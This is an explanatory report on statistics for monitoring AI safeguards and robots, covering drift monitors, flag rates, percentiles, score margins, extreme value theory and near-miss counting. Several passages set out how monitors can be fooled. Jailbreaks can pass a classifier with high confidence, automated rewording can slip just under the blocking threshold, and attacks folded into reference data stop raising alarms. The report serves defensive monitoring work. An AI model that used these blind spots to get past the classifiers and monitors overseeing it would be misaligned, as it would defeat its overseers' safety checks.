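In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors for particular harms detect changes that a global measure misses. They trained a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, to recognise toxic comments in older Civil Comments data and applied it to 6,500 comments from 2017. In a second test, they trained it on Jigsaw, another comment collection, and applied it to 3,000 examples from DynaHate, a set of hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers.

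The global measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance between the frequencies of short character sequences in the old and new texts. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical. The other monitors measured changes from the reference sample in attacks on people's identity (such as their religion or ethnicity), the classifier's uncertainty, the toxicity it predicted, and the share of all comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier. Each monitor had its own alert threshold, and any one monitor could trigger a classifier update.

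| Monitor | Needs human labels | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global text distance | No | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Identity-attack rate | Yes | +0.033 (alert) | not available |
| Identity-attack score | Yes | +0.031 (alert) | not available |
| Uncertainty (entropy) | No | +0.007 | +0.219 (alert) |
| Mean predicted toxicity | No | −0.001 | +0.141 (alert) |
| Share predicted toxic | No | −0.001 | +0.165 (alert) |
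| Toxic comments missed | Yes | +0.012 (alert) | +0.131 (alert) |

Xin and colleagues conclude that global drift alone is not a sufficient signal, and the Civil Comments result supports them. But every monitor that raised an alert in that test relied on human labels, and all four that can run on unlabelled traffic raised none. The result therefore supports labelling a sample of traffic by type of harm more than it supports adding automatic monitors. For live use, they suggest substitutes for the labels, such as delayed reviews, disagreement between models or lists of risky words, but their experiments used the true labels.

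The DynaHate result depends more on where Xin and colleagues set the alert threshold. The global distance was 0.280, just short of the 0.30 that would have raised an alert, and a threshold of 0.25 would have caught the shift. By contrast, the threshold for missed comments was an increase of only 0.005. Even if the reference figure were exact, a sample of 6,500 comments without any drift would exceed that threshold by chance about one time in 20. Performance on Civil Comments also degraded only slightly. The classifier caught 84.5% of toxic comments, and they had set its blocking threshold to catch 85%.

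The monitor for missed comments tracks the share of all comments that are toxic and missed, so this share rises when more comments are toxic, even if the classifier catches the same proportion of them. The published figures imply that about 55% of the DynaHate comments were toxic. If the classifier caught exactly the target 85% of toxic comments in the reference sample, only about 19% of that sample was toxic. The change in mix alone would then have raised the share of missed comments from 2.8% to 8.3%, which is about 40% of the recorded increase. The rest came from a fall in the catch rate to 71.1%.

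After the alerts, the researchers updated the classifier with 800 examples, chosen mainly because the classifier was likely to get them wrong. Its catch rate rose to 87.8% on Civil Comments and 85.2% on DynaHate. Updating it instead with 800 random examples, balanced between toxic and non-toxic, gave catch rates of 85.0% and 81.7%. The researchers also report that the random update left a smaller share of missed comments, which contradicts its lower catch rate if all versions were tested on the same comments.

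### Why a flag rate is not an error rate

The flag rate and the block rate (the share of exchanges that the safeguard blocks) do not depend on whether the verdicts were right. A program that flagged 1,095 of the million daily exchanges at random would have the same flag rate as the healthy safeguard but would catch about one harmful exchange every nine days.

The flag rate also barely changes when new kinds of attack get past the classifier. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that harm the classifier misses is counted as passed traffic, so the number of blocks stays the same. If attackers add 500 successful requests a day to the invented service, its flag count stays at 1,095 and its flag rate falls by 0.05% of its value.

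At Uber, Pal and colleagues track each agent's allow and block rates to find interactions worth investigating, but they don't treat these as error rates. To estimate error rates, they have a stronger model judge interactions without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then review the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. The sample is needed because both models can miss the same attack.

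The flag rate does respond to large failures. If the hypothetical service's false-positive rate doubled, daily flags would rise to about 2,095, which is 30 standard deviations above normal. Separate flag rates for each language or customer are more informative than the total, because if a filter breaks for one customer, that customer's flags may drop to zero.

### Percentiles

The usual replacement for a mean is a percentile. The 99th percentile, or p99, is a value with at least 99% of observations at or below it and at least 1% at or above it. Operators watch high percentiles when high values are bad, as with the time a check takes, and would watch low percentiles for confidence, where low values are bad.

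Percentiles work well for timing. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose success rate stays at 96% after a camera update, while the p99 of its control loop rises from 72 to 128 milliseconds against a deadline of 100. Pal and colleagues measured a similar difference in their guardrail model. As load rose from 5 to 50 requests a second, the median time rose from 19 to 25 milliseconds and the 90th percentile from 57 to 61, but the p99 rose from 77 to 104 and crossed 100 milliseconds at 30 requests a second. In a service that skips checks which take too long, as Azure OpenAI does, a p99 above the time limit means that at least 1% of exchanges go unchecked, which would be 10,000 a day in the invented service.

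Percentiles can also dilute failures. The 1st percentile of a million confidences is the 10,000th lowest. Adding 45 exchanges with a confidence of 0.55 makes the old 9,955th lowest value the new 10,000th lowest, and the two values are nearly identical. A percentile moves noticeably only when the failures make up a substantial part of its tail.

A more extreme percentile depends on fewer observations. The service handles about 42,000 exchanges an hour, so 417 lie beyond the hourly 99th percentile and only four beyond the 99.99th. With so few observations, the 99.99th percentile varies greatly from hour to hour. The minimum and maximum, the most extreme choices, each depend on a single observation.

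Percentiles also cannot be averaged across servers or hours. Suppose one server makes 900 checks that take 20 milliseconds each, and another makes 100 checks that take 200 milliseconds each. Their p99s are 20 and 200, which average 110, but the p99 of all 1,000 checks is 200. Their p90s also average 110, but the p90 of all 1,000 checks is 20. Weighting the servers by traffic gives 38, which is wrong for both the p90 and the p99.

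Hartmann's solution is to store histograms, which count the observations in each of a fixed set of ranges. If every server uses the same ranges, an operator can add up the counts and calculate an approximate percentile for the whole system. For scores between 0 and 1, a hundred ranges of width 0.01 would be enough for most purposes, and each server would store only a hundred numbers an hour.

### Counts beyond a fixed limit

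A simpler approach is to count the observations that exceed a limit. In an example from Schlossnagle's (2019) talk on measuring response times, 2,262 of 60,124 requests were too slow, so 96.2% were acceptable. Operators can add these counts across servers and hours, but he notes that they have to choose the limit in advance and can't apply a new one to old data. Histograms largely avoid this problem, as long as the new limit falls on the edge of one of their ranges.

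For a classifier, the count might cover scores from 0.40 up to the blocking threshold of 0.50. If the invented service normally has 400 such exchanges a day, the 45 misses that now score 0.45 raise the count to 445. This is a change of 2.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 for the total number of flags and less than half of one for mean confidence. If the misses score 0.10 instead, they fall outside the range and the count does not detect them.

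The limit must also stay fixed. Hartmann retells a story about a database contract that defined an outlier as a response more than three standard deviations from the mean. A programmer remembered that 0.3% of a bell curve lies beyond that point and reported the slowest 0.3% of queries. This method counts 0.3% of queries as outliers every day, however well or badly the database performs.

Sandoval and Topcu built a monitor that counts how many of a safety classifier's verdicts look likely to be wrong and raises an alarm if the counts stay above their normal level. They trained probes on the classifier's internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict was to be wrong, because confident misses do not have unusual scores. One probe handled exchanges the classifier had called safe, where any error is a miss, and another handled those it had called unsafe, where any error is a false positive.

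The monitor was tested on the classifier Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm that the probes had not seen. Each run began with 2,000 ordinary exchanges, and over the next 19,000 the share from one new category rose steadily from 0 to 30%. There were ten runs per category, and the monitor was compared with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of old and new scores.

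| | Counts of likely errors | Test on all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Median attack share at alarm | 11.5% | 13.4% |
| False alarms on clean traffic | 14 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

Counting gave slightly earlier warnings but many more false alarms, so this comparison does not clearly favour it. Both methods also needed a large attack to trigger an alarm. By the median alarm, about 420 exchanges from the new category had arrived, and they made up more than a tenth of current traffic. Harmful exchanges in the invented service make up 0.01% of traffic, a share over a thousand times smaller.

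The probes had a clearer advantage in finding individual misses. When Sandoval and Topcu gave the probes only the classifier's confidence score, the probes found 9 to 49 percentage points fewer of the harmful exchanges the classifier had missed.

### The mean of the worst cases

A percentile marks where the tail begins but doesn't show how far it extends. The mean of the worst 1% of cases, which financial analysts call expected shortfall, depends on every value in the tail. Suppose 1,000 checks have a p99 of 90 milliseconds and the ten slowest take 95 milliseconds each. If one of those ten instead hangs for 5,000 milliseconds, the p99 is still 90, but the mean of the worst ten rises from 95 to 585.5.

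The example also shows that one extreme case can dominate a tail mean, which is its main weakness. Trimmed means avoid this by discarding the most extreme values before averaging. But Brooker (2021) warns that cutting off the slow end of response times loses the effects that may matter most, and that no single summary statistic gives the full picture.

Tail means are best for quantities that can become arbitrarily bad, such as delay or financial loss. They are less useful for confidence, which cannot go below 0.5 when the blocking threshold is 0.5. There are always some ambiguous harmless exchanges, so the hundred lowest confidences in a million are probably close to 0.5 already, and their mean can barely fall any further.

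### The worst group

A good average can hide a failing group, so the operator can apply the requirement to each group separately. Yang and colleagues propose this as a condition for releasing a robot model. In every safety-critical scenario, the lower confidence bound on the model's success rate must reach a set minimum, the upper bound on its rate of unsafe actions must stay below a set maximum, and its p99 latency must meet the deadline. Strong performance in an easy scenario cannot compensate for a violation in another.

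In a hypothetical warehouse, Model A completes 94% of tasks and Model B completes 91%, each in 1,000 trials with people present. Model A performs 12 unsafe actions and Model B performs 2, so the one-sided 95% upper bounds on their unsafe action rates are 1.91% and 0.60%. If the upper bound must not exceed 1%, Model A fails despite its higher average completion rate. Model B passes but still has to meet the minimum success rate in every scenario.

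The confidence bound matters because estimates from small groups are noisy. If a safeguard catches 9 of 10 known harmful examples in one language and 180 of 200 in another, both catch rates are 90%, but their one-sided 95% lower bounds are 65% and 86%. A rule that requires a lower bound of at least 80% would reject the first language for lack of data, which is sensible before release. During operation, the same rule would trigger constant alerts for every small group, so the operator should instead raise an alert only when the upper bound is too low. The upper bound for 9 of 10 is 98%, which gives no reason for an alert. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes formal tests for whether a subgroup's performance has fallen since deployment and whether it is below a specified level.

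Monitoring many groups produces more false alarms, and some groups have no data. Yang and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that must handle a crowded corridor at night with a wet floor and a wheelchair user. A hundred thousand daytime runs in empty corridors provide no evidence about that situation.

The operator also has to know which groups to look for. According to *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for medical imaging, models can fail on particular recording devices without any clear sign in the aggregate results. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) notes that hospitals often lack the patient data needed to compare groups. It evaluates algorithms that find groups automatically from a model's internal representation of each case, and concludes that this approach is practical for monitoring. However,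 the algorithms' output is hard to check because the true groups are unknown. Measuring a performance gap between the groups also still requires correct labels, so for a safeguard this approach would help organise the review of exchanges but could not replace it.

### Short and long windows

Rare failures and brief failures need different time windows. The next table shows the number of flags in the invented service when the check is off for one hour, and when the catch rate is 50% throughout. The figures in brackets show how far the number of flags drops, measured in standard deviations and counting only chance variation.

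| Window | Normal | Check off for one hour | Catch rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| That hour | 46 | 0 (6.8) | 44 (0.3) |
| That day | 1,095 | 1,049 (1.4) | 1,050 (1.4) |
| 30 days | 32,850 | 32,800 (0.3) | 31,500 (7.5) |

The daily count is almost the same in both cases and gives little warning of either. The hourly count shows the outage immediately, while only the monthly count changes much when the catch rate halves. An operator who watches both hourly and monthly counts can therefore notice failures that a daily count misses.

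The figure of 7.5 standard deviations overstates what the monthly window can detect, because it is calculated as if nothing else changes during the month. If traffic shrinks by 4%, or the false-positive rate falls from 0.1% to 0.0955%, the number of flags drops by about as much. A longer window reduces chance variation but not the effect of these changes.

Comparing a short window with a long one can also miss a slow decline. If the catch rate falls by one percentage point a week, the average over the past 30 days is never more than about two points above the current value, however long the decline continues. Comparing against a fixed reference from launch avoids this. Sandoval and Topcu found a related problem when they simulated a series of attacks. After adapting the system to each attack, they added that attack to the reference data. In two of five simulations, the fourth or fifth attack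 no longer raised an alarm.

### What averages are good for

Averages are still the right tool when the total matters. Brooker defends them for throughput, the amount of work a system handles in a given time. If reviewers need two minutes per flag on average, 1,095 flags a day require 36.5 hours of work, a total that can't be calculated from the median time per flag. Averages are also easy to combine, since a mean and a count from each server are enough to calculate the exact mean for the whole system.

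Averages can also reveal failures that affect most of the traffic. If an update lowers every confidence score by 0.05, the mean falls by 0.05, a thousand times its daily chance variation in the invented service. A percentile would also detect that change but would need more data to be as precise.

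## What minimum margin measures and how to read it

A margin is the signed distance between a measured quantity and the limit it must not cross, and the minimum margin is the smallest such distance over a rolling window. Unlike an average, it depends on a single case, the one that came closest to the limit. In the monitoring of AI systems, "margin" can mean at least three different things:

| Margin | Formula | Example |
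|---|---|---|
| Score margin | blocking threshold − score | 0.50 − 0.47 = 0.03 |
| Physical clearance | measured distance − required distance | 2.00 m − 1.90 m = 0.10 m |
| Release margin | permitted failure rate − upper confidence bound on the failure rate | 1% − 0.61% = 0.39 percentage points |

A negative score margin means the safeguard has flagged an exchange, as it is designed to do. A negative clearance means a robot is too close to a person. A negative release margin means the evidence no longer supports the decision to approve the system.

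### Score margin

Operators should take the minimum score margin only over exchanges that the safeguard lets through. If they included flagged exchanges, the minimum would be the margin of the highest-scoring one. When the blocking threshold is 0.5, the classifier's confidence in letting an exchange through equals 0.5 plus the margin. The minimum margin is therefore 0.5 less than the lowest confidence among passed exchanges, and it has the same weaknesses as confidence.

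The minimum margin can still reveal a failure that rolling confidence hides. In the earlier example, an update lowers every score by 0.3 and rolling confidence rises. Before the update, nothing scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so the minimum margin was at least 0.10. After it, harmful exchanges with scores just under 0.5 go through, and the minimum margin drops almost to zero. In the invented chat service, about 400 exchanges a day already score between 0.40 and 0.50, so the minimum margin is always close to zero and would barely react to such an update.

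Recalibration also changes score margins, so margins from before and after it are not comparable. For example, if temperature scaling divides every logit by 2, a score of 0.45 becomes 0.475 and its margin falls from 0.05 to 0.025, although every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same.

### Physical clearance

For a robot that works near people, the limit is the distance it needs in order to stop in time. Yang and colleagues calculate it as follows:

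required distance = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + v_r² ÷ (2a) + C

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the robot's reaction time, a is its braking deceleration, and T_s = v_r ÷ a is its braking time. C is an allowance for position errors and for a person reaching towards the robot. In their example, the person moves at 1.6 m/s and the robot at 1.0 m/s, the reaction time is 0.2 seconds, the deceleration is 2.0 m/s² and the allowance is 0.33 m. The four terms are 1.12, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.33 m, which add up to 1.90 m.

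The required distance grows as the robot wears out. Yang and colleagues suppose that the reaction time increases by 60 milliseconds, braking weakens to 1.2 m/s² and the allowance grows by 0.10 m. The required distance then rises from 1.90 m to 2.86 m, and the weaker brakes account for 0.70 m of the increase. If the robot is 2.00 m from a person, its clearance is −0.86 m. An operator who still subtracts 1.90 m would calculate a clearance of +0.10 m and conclude that the distance is safe.

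The time the AI model takes to compute an action also counts as reaction time, so every additional 100 milliseconds adds 0.26 m to the required distance. Yang and colleagues point out that clearance could have fallen below zero between measurements even if every measurement was non-negative. At these speeds, the person and the robot can come 0.26 m closer in the 100 milliseconds between two readings.

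### Release margin

A release decision normally gives a yes or a no, which does not record how close the system came to failing. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the distance to each criterion. For unsafe actions, it is:

release margin = permitted rate − upper confidence bound on the observed rate

They give a hypothetical robot that may perform unsafe actions in at most 1% of episodes and whose 99th-percentile control-loop time must not exceed 100 milliseconds:

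| | At release | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 4 in 1,500 episodes | 10 in 2,000 episodes |
| Observed rate | 0.27% | 0.50% |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 0.61% | 0.85% |
| Margin to the 1% limit | 0.39 points | 0.15 points |
| 99th-percentile loop time | 60 ms | 88 ms |
| Margin to the deadline | 40 ms | 12 ms |

The robot passes both criteria both times, so a dashboard that showed only passes and failures would not change. The margins show that the robot was much closer to both limits the second time.

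The drop in the first margin may still be due to chance, and Yang and colleagues say that establishing a real change requires a separate analysis. A simple version assumes that the rate never changed and that the 14 unsafe actions fell at random among the 3,500 episodes. Ten or more of them would then land in the later 2,000 episodes about 21% of the time. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the robot has become less safe, but a good reason to collect more data.

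The release margin also depends on the amount of evidence. If the later test had found 20 unsafe actions in 4,000 episodes, the observed rate would still be 0.50%, but the upper bound would be about 0.73% and the margin 0.27 points. A robot with no unsafe actions in 100 episodes has an upper bound of 2.95% and a margin of −1.95 points. It would need at least 299 episodes, all without an unsafe action, for a positive margin. An operator should therefore check the observed rate and the number of episodes alongside the margin.

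The same formula works for a text classifier if the operator has labelled examples. The failure rate is then the share of known harmful examples that the classifier misses, and the permitted rate is a policy decision.

### Why margins in different units need separate minima

Yang and colleagues write that a minimum across different units "means nothing", so a dashboard should not show the smallest of all the margins as a single number. In their example, the later margins are 0.15 percentage points and 12 milliseconds, so the minimum appears to be 0.15 and the unsafe-action rate looks more urgent. If the operator records time in seconds, the second margin becomes 0.012 and the deadline looks more urgent, even though the robot is the same.

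An operator who needs one number can divide each margin by its limit to remove the units, as long as the separate values remain visible. The robot has 15% of its permitted unsafe-action rate left and 12% of its deadline. These fractions can share a graph, but the same fraction can mean different levels of danger for different limits. If an independent system stops the robot safely, using up the last 12% of its deadline may only make it pause.

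### An alarm score that stays at zero

Yang and colleagues propose a combined alarm score of this kind for robots. It has four terms, which cover the distance to people, the control-loop time, the rate of human interventions and emergency stops, and the calibration error. For the last three, each term is:

max(0, (measured value − limit) ÷ limit)

The distance term is the shortfall from the required distance, divided by the required distance, again with negative values set to zero. The alarm score is the largest of the four terms.

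With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, loop times of 60, 88 and 99 milliseconds all give a timing term of 0, because the term rises only after the robot misses the deadline. In the earlier example, a camera update raised the 99th percentile from 72 to 128 milliseconds, so the term rose from 0 to 0.28. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the score records violations and that advance warning has to come from elsewhere. They add that a score of zero shows only that these four signals are within their limits, and that the score is not the probability of an accident.

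The formula must also use the current limit. When the worn robot is 2.00 m from a person, the distance term is 0 with the original requirement of 1.90 m, but 0.30 with the updated requirement of 2.86 m.

Keeping the negative values is a simple way to get an earlier warning. The timing term would then rise from −0.40 at 60 milliseconds to −0.12 at 88, and an alert threshold of −0.15 would warn the operators before the robot missed its deadline.

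### A minimum falls as traffic grows

The minimum score margin depends on how many exchanges the safeguard handles. Let F(m) be the share of exchanges with a margin below m. If the exchanges are independent, each has a probability of 1 − F(m) of staying at or above m, and the probability that all n of them do so is (1 − F(m))ⁿ. Therefore:

P(minimum below m) = 1 − (1 − F(m))ⁿ

Suppose the safeguard lets through 1 exchange in 100,000 with a score less than 0.01 below the blocking threshold:

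| Exchanges | Expected number within 0.01 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A service that grows from 10,000 to a million exchanges a day will therefore go from rarely recording a margin below 0.01 to recording one almost every day, even if the safeguard and its users have not changed. A drop in the number of scored exchanges is more dangerous because it can look like an improvement. If the check stops running on half of the traffic, the minimum margin on the dashboard tends to rise even though the safeguard is checking fewer exchanges.

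Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested the equivalent formula for a maximum. They estimated the probability that a language model would respond with harmful content to each of 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. Using 30% of the rewordings, they predicted how likely the highest probability among a given number of the remaining ones was to exceed various levels. The predictions were reliable. However, each original request had 25 rewordings, and the random split probably put some of them in both groups, which makes the test easier than predicting risk from requests unrelated to those already seen.

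The formula also fails when exchanges are related. Suppose close approaches arrive in bursts of ten because each attacker tries ten similar wordings. The average is still one per 100,000 exchanges, but the chance of seeing any in a given 100,000 drops from 63% to about 10%. A single low minimum may then come from a series of attempts, but a reader cannot tell this from the minimum alone.

### More stable measures

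One remedy is to take minima over blocks with equal numbers of exchanges, such as 100,000. If the blocks covered equal lengths of time instead, a quiet hour at night would look safer than a busy one. In the example above, about 63% of blocks have a minimum below 0.01, however much traffic the service has.

Another option is to track a low percentile of the margin. In a million exchanges, the 0.01st percentile is the 100th smallest margin. More traffic makes this value more precise without pushing it towards zero. But like percentiles of confidence, it can hide a small change.

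The third option is the rate of close approaches, which divides the earlier count of scores just below the threshold by the total number of exchanges. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) uses a similar measure, called margin density, to detect drift without labels. It tracks how many examples fall within a fixed distance of a classifier's boundary and flags a sudden increase or decrease as possible drift. A decrease matters because an update can push scores away from the boundary in the wrong direction. Whether a close approach should also count as a near miss is a separate question.

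For a service with a million exchanges a day, the rate is usually the most sensitive of these measures. If the number of exchanges within 0.01 of the threshold doubles from 10 to 20 a day, the daily count rises by 3.2 standard deviations, but the number of blocks with a minimum below 0.01 rises by only 1.5 standard deviations, from about 6.3 to 8.6 out of ten. Block minima are less sensitive because they keep only the closest approach in each block. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval road safety* (2023), a study of a pedestrian-crossing measure, favors counting values beyond a threshold for the same reason. It also allows for dependence between consecutive extreme values.

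### Extreme value theory

These measures describe how often a quantity comes close to its limit. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, estimates how often the quantity will cross a limit it has rarely or never crossed. Road engineers use it because crashes at any one junction are too rare to count reliably without waiting years. *NsBM-GAT* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with the first concrete model of this kind. The data are traffic conflicts, in which two road users would collide if neither changed course.

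With invented numbers, the most common version works like this:

1. For each conflict, engineers record the minimum time to collision, which is the smallest value of the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they are approaching each other. A value of zero is a crash.
2. They choose a threshold, such as 1.2 seconds, and keep only the conflicts below it.
3. For each of these, they calculate the excess y, which is how far below the threshold it went. A conflict with a minimum of 0.9 seconds has an excess of 0.3.
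4. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. Under this distribution, the probability that an excess is larger than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. The theory shows that excesses over a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow this distribution for a wide range of data.
5. They set y to 1.2, which corresponds to a crash. If σ = 0.3 and ξ = −0.2, the probability is (1 − 0.8)⁵ = 0.00032 per conflict.
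6. They multiply by the expected number of conflicts. If cameras recorded 40 such conflicts in 100 hours, there would be about 3,504 in a year, which gives 1.1 crashes a year.

The alternative is to keep only the most extreme value in each block of time and fit a generalised extreme value distribution to those values.

The threshold is hard to choose because one that is too loose lets ordinary driving affect the estimate, while one that is too strict leaves too few conflicts to fit. Engineers usually try several thresholds and look for a range where the fitted parameters stay stable. Pan Liu (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*, warns that a subjective choice can bias the estimate and proposes estimating the threshold together with the other parameters.

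Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested the method on five junctions in Leeds. They used a machine-learning model of human driving to simulate an hour of traffic at each junction five times, then compared the predictions with police records from 2021 to 2023. All five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the real crash rates when they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, but only three did when they pooled the five hours before fitting.

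This supports the method only modestly, because the intervals were wide. At one junction with one crash a year, the interval ran from 0.21 to 2.92. The two ways of fitting predicted 1.79 and 0.01 crashes a year there, so the choice between them, which seems minor, changed the estimate by a factor of more than 100. At another junction, the pooled fit implied that vehicles could never get closer than about 0.2 seconds from a collision, so it predicted no crashes, but the police had recorded 0.67 a year.

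The simulation also has to produce realistic conflicts. A traditional simulator with fixed driving rules gave invalid fits at four junctions and predicted zero crashes at the fifth. The crashes simulated by the machine-learning model did not predict real crash rates. They implied 47,304 crashes a year at a junction that had 2.67, even though the conflicts from the same simulations gave reasonable estimates.

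The published scaling formula is also incomplete. Liu, Prato and Markkula multiply the crash probability only by the number of observation periods in a year, and *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes the same calculation. This is correct if the probability is per observation period, but the fitted distribution gives a probability per conflict, so the calculation should also include the number of conflicts, as in step 6.

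Extreme value theory is useful for a safeguard only if crossing the limit is a rare failure. It adds little for score margins, because crossing the blocking threshold only produces a flag, and the operator can already count a thousand flags a day. It could help estimate how often a check will exceed its time limit when this has not yet happened.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to the language model that a safeguard protects. For each query, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. They then used the ten highest probabilities among 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared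 with 72% for a method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability in real time to see how close a model is to harmful behaviour. This would be more informative than a score margin because it measures the chance of the harmful output itself. It would also take much more compute, since estimating the probability for one query can require hundreds of responses. The forecasts assume that future queries resemble past ones, and attackers can break that assumption by changing their approach.

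### Misses with a comfortable margin

The main objection to score margins is that, like rolling confidence, they do not show confident misses. If a classifier gives a harmful exchange a score of 0.01, the exchange goes through with a margin of 0.49, almost the largest possible. If every jailbreak that gets past the classifier scores this low, the minimum margin and the rate of close approaches can stay steady while the catch rate falls to zero.

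Guard models can miss many harmful items. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because some items were outside the categories they were designed to cover. They were better calibrated than general-purpose models and raised fewer false alarms. One type of missed item in the benchmark is a statement that excludes a group of people without using a slur. A classifier that relies on offensive words is unlikely to score such a statement near the threshold.

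A verdict with a large margin can still be easy to change. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed prompts to guard models one piece at a time and recorded the scores. In their examples, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it to another position could reverse that verdict. The margin measures distance in score, while an attacker cares about how many words need to change, and one can be large when the other is small.

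How informative the margin is depends on the classifier. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict with ResponseGuard, which gives a score directly. Of the reasoning model's scores, 99.8% were practically 0 or 1. With a blocking threshold of 0.5, nearly every exchange it passes has practically the maximum margin, whether or not the verdict is right, so the minimum margin depends on the few remaining scores.

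ResponseGuard's scores were well calibrated, with an ECE of 4.3%. Its error rate was 17.2% overall but 5.5% on the half of cases where it was most confident. About 84% of its errors were therefore in the half with the smaller margins. This is a good result for deciding which exchanges people should review, but the other 16% of errors were among the confident verdicts. The test also used benchmark data, whereas attackers in live traffic look for harmful content that the classifier confidently misses.

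Score margins show when exchanges are crowding just below the threshold. This may mean that ordinary traffic has become more ambiguous, or that an update has shifted the scores. It may also come from an attacker with an automated tool that rewords a request and stops at the first version that passes, which will often score only slightly below the threshold. Someone has to read a sample of these exchanges to find out which explanation is right.

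Physical clearance has less of this weakness because the distance between a robot and a person is part of the hazard. A robot cannot hit someone while it is actually 2 m away. If the measured distance and the required stopping distance are both correct, the clearance shows whether the robot has time to stop and how much room for error remains.

For minimum margin, the equivalent of a confident miss is a measurement error. If the sensors miss a person, the system may report a comfortable clearance based on the nearest person it did detect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that monitors can fail because of outdated information or incomplete coverage. Its early warning signs also include repeated replanning, tasks that take longer than usual and a less secure grip on objects, none of which depend on measuring the distance to a person.

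## What counts as a near miss and what the count shows

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because a later barrier stopped it or by chance. Many industries count near misses because they are more common than accidents and engineers can learn from them without anyone getting hurt. For an AI safeguard, the term could apply to several kinds of event, and the count can rise when a system becomes safer and fall when it becomes more dangerous.

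### Four candidates

Suppose a chatbot has two layers of protection. The first checks the user's prompt, and the second checks the model's response before the user sees it. At least four kinds of event might count as near misses:

| Event | Barrier that failed | Near miss? |
|---|---|---|
| The first layer blocks a harmful request | None | No, a blocked attempt |
| The first layer misses it and the second blocks the response | The first layer | Yes |
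| A monitor flags the exchange after the user has read the response | Both layers | Only if something else prevented harm |
| An exchange scores 0.47 with a blocking threshold of 0.50 | Unknown | No, a close approach |

Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude to help write a grant application for chikungunya virus research at a military institute. Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked the request. The project involved gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more transmissible or more deadly. A count of such blocks measures how often people make such requests, but not how close they come to succeeding. Some of the requests may be legitimate, and Anthropic acknowledged that similar research could lead to better vaccines.

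Some blocked attempts may also count as near misses. The US workplace safety regulator defines a near miss as an incident that caused no damage or injury but easily could have, given a slight shift in time or position. A harmful request that scores 0.51 and gets blocked at a threshold of 0.50 arguably fits that definition. An operator can record such cases separately, but most blocked attempts don't score this close to the threshold.

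The clearest near miss is a harmful exchange that one layer misses and another catches. It proves that the first layer failed on a real case, and the log contains the wording that got past it.

A late catch is more serious because a user who has read instructions for making a nerve agent still has them after the operator closes the account. The operator should record the exchange as a miss, along with how long it took to flag, and call it a near miss only if there is evidence that something prevented the harm. For example, the jailbreak may have made the model too inaccurate to give working instructions.

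Most exchanges that score just under the blocking threshold, at 0.47 for example, may be harmless, so such a score is not evidence of harm. If one of these exchanges is harmful, the safeguard has let it through, and it counts as a miss rather than a near miss unless another layer stops it.

Operators should count first-layer blocks and second-layer catches separately, because a combined total can obscure changes in the smaller count. If the first layer blocks 95 harmful requests a day and the second catches 2 more, the total is 97. If the second layer's catches doubled to 4, the total would rise by only about 2%.

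### Anthropic's self-assessment

Some monitors are designed to detect harm after the model has responded. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation's safety. The model reports whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

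The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the server still holds the results in memory. The model only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in a Bangladeshi newspaper, puts the extra computation at under 2%, compared with about 24% for an earlier Anthropic safeguard. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system flags conversations for review but leaves blocking to the company's real-time safeguards.

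Recording whether Claude refused helps sort the flags. If Claude refused, the event is an attempt blocked by the model's own refusal. If Claude answered, someone has to find out whether another safeguard stopped the response or the user received it.

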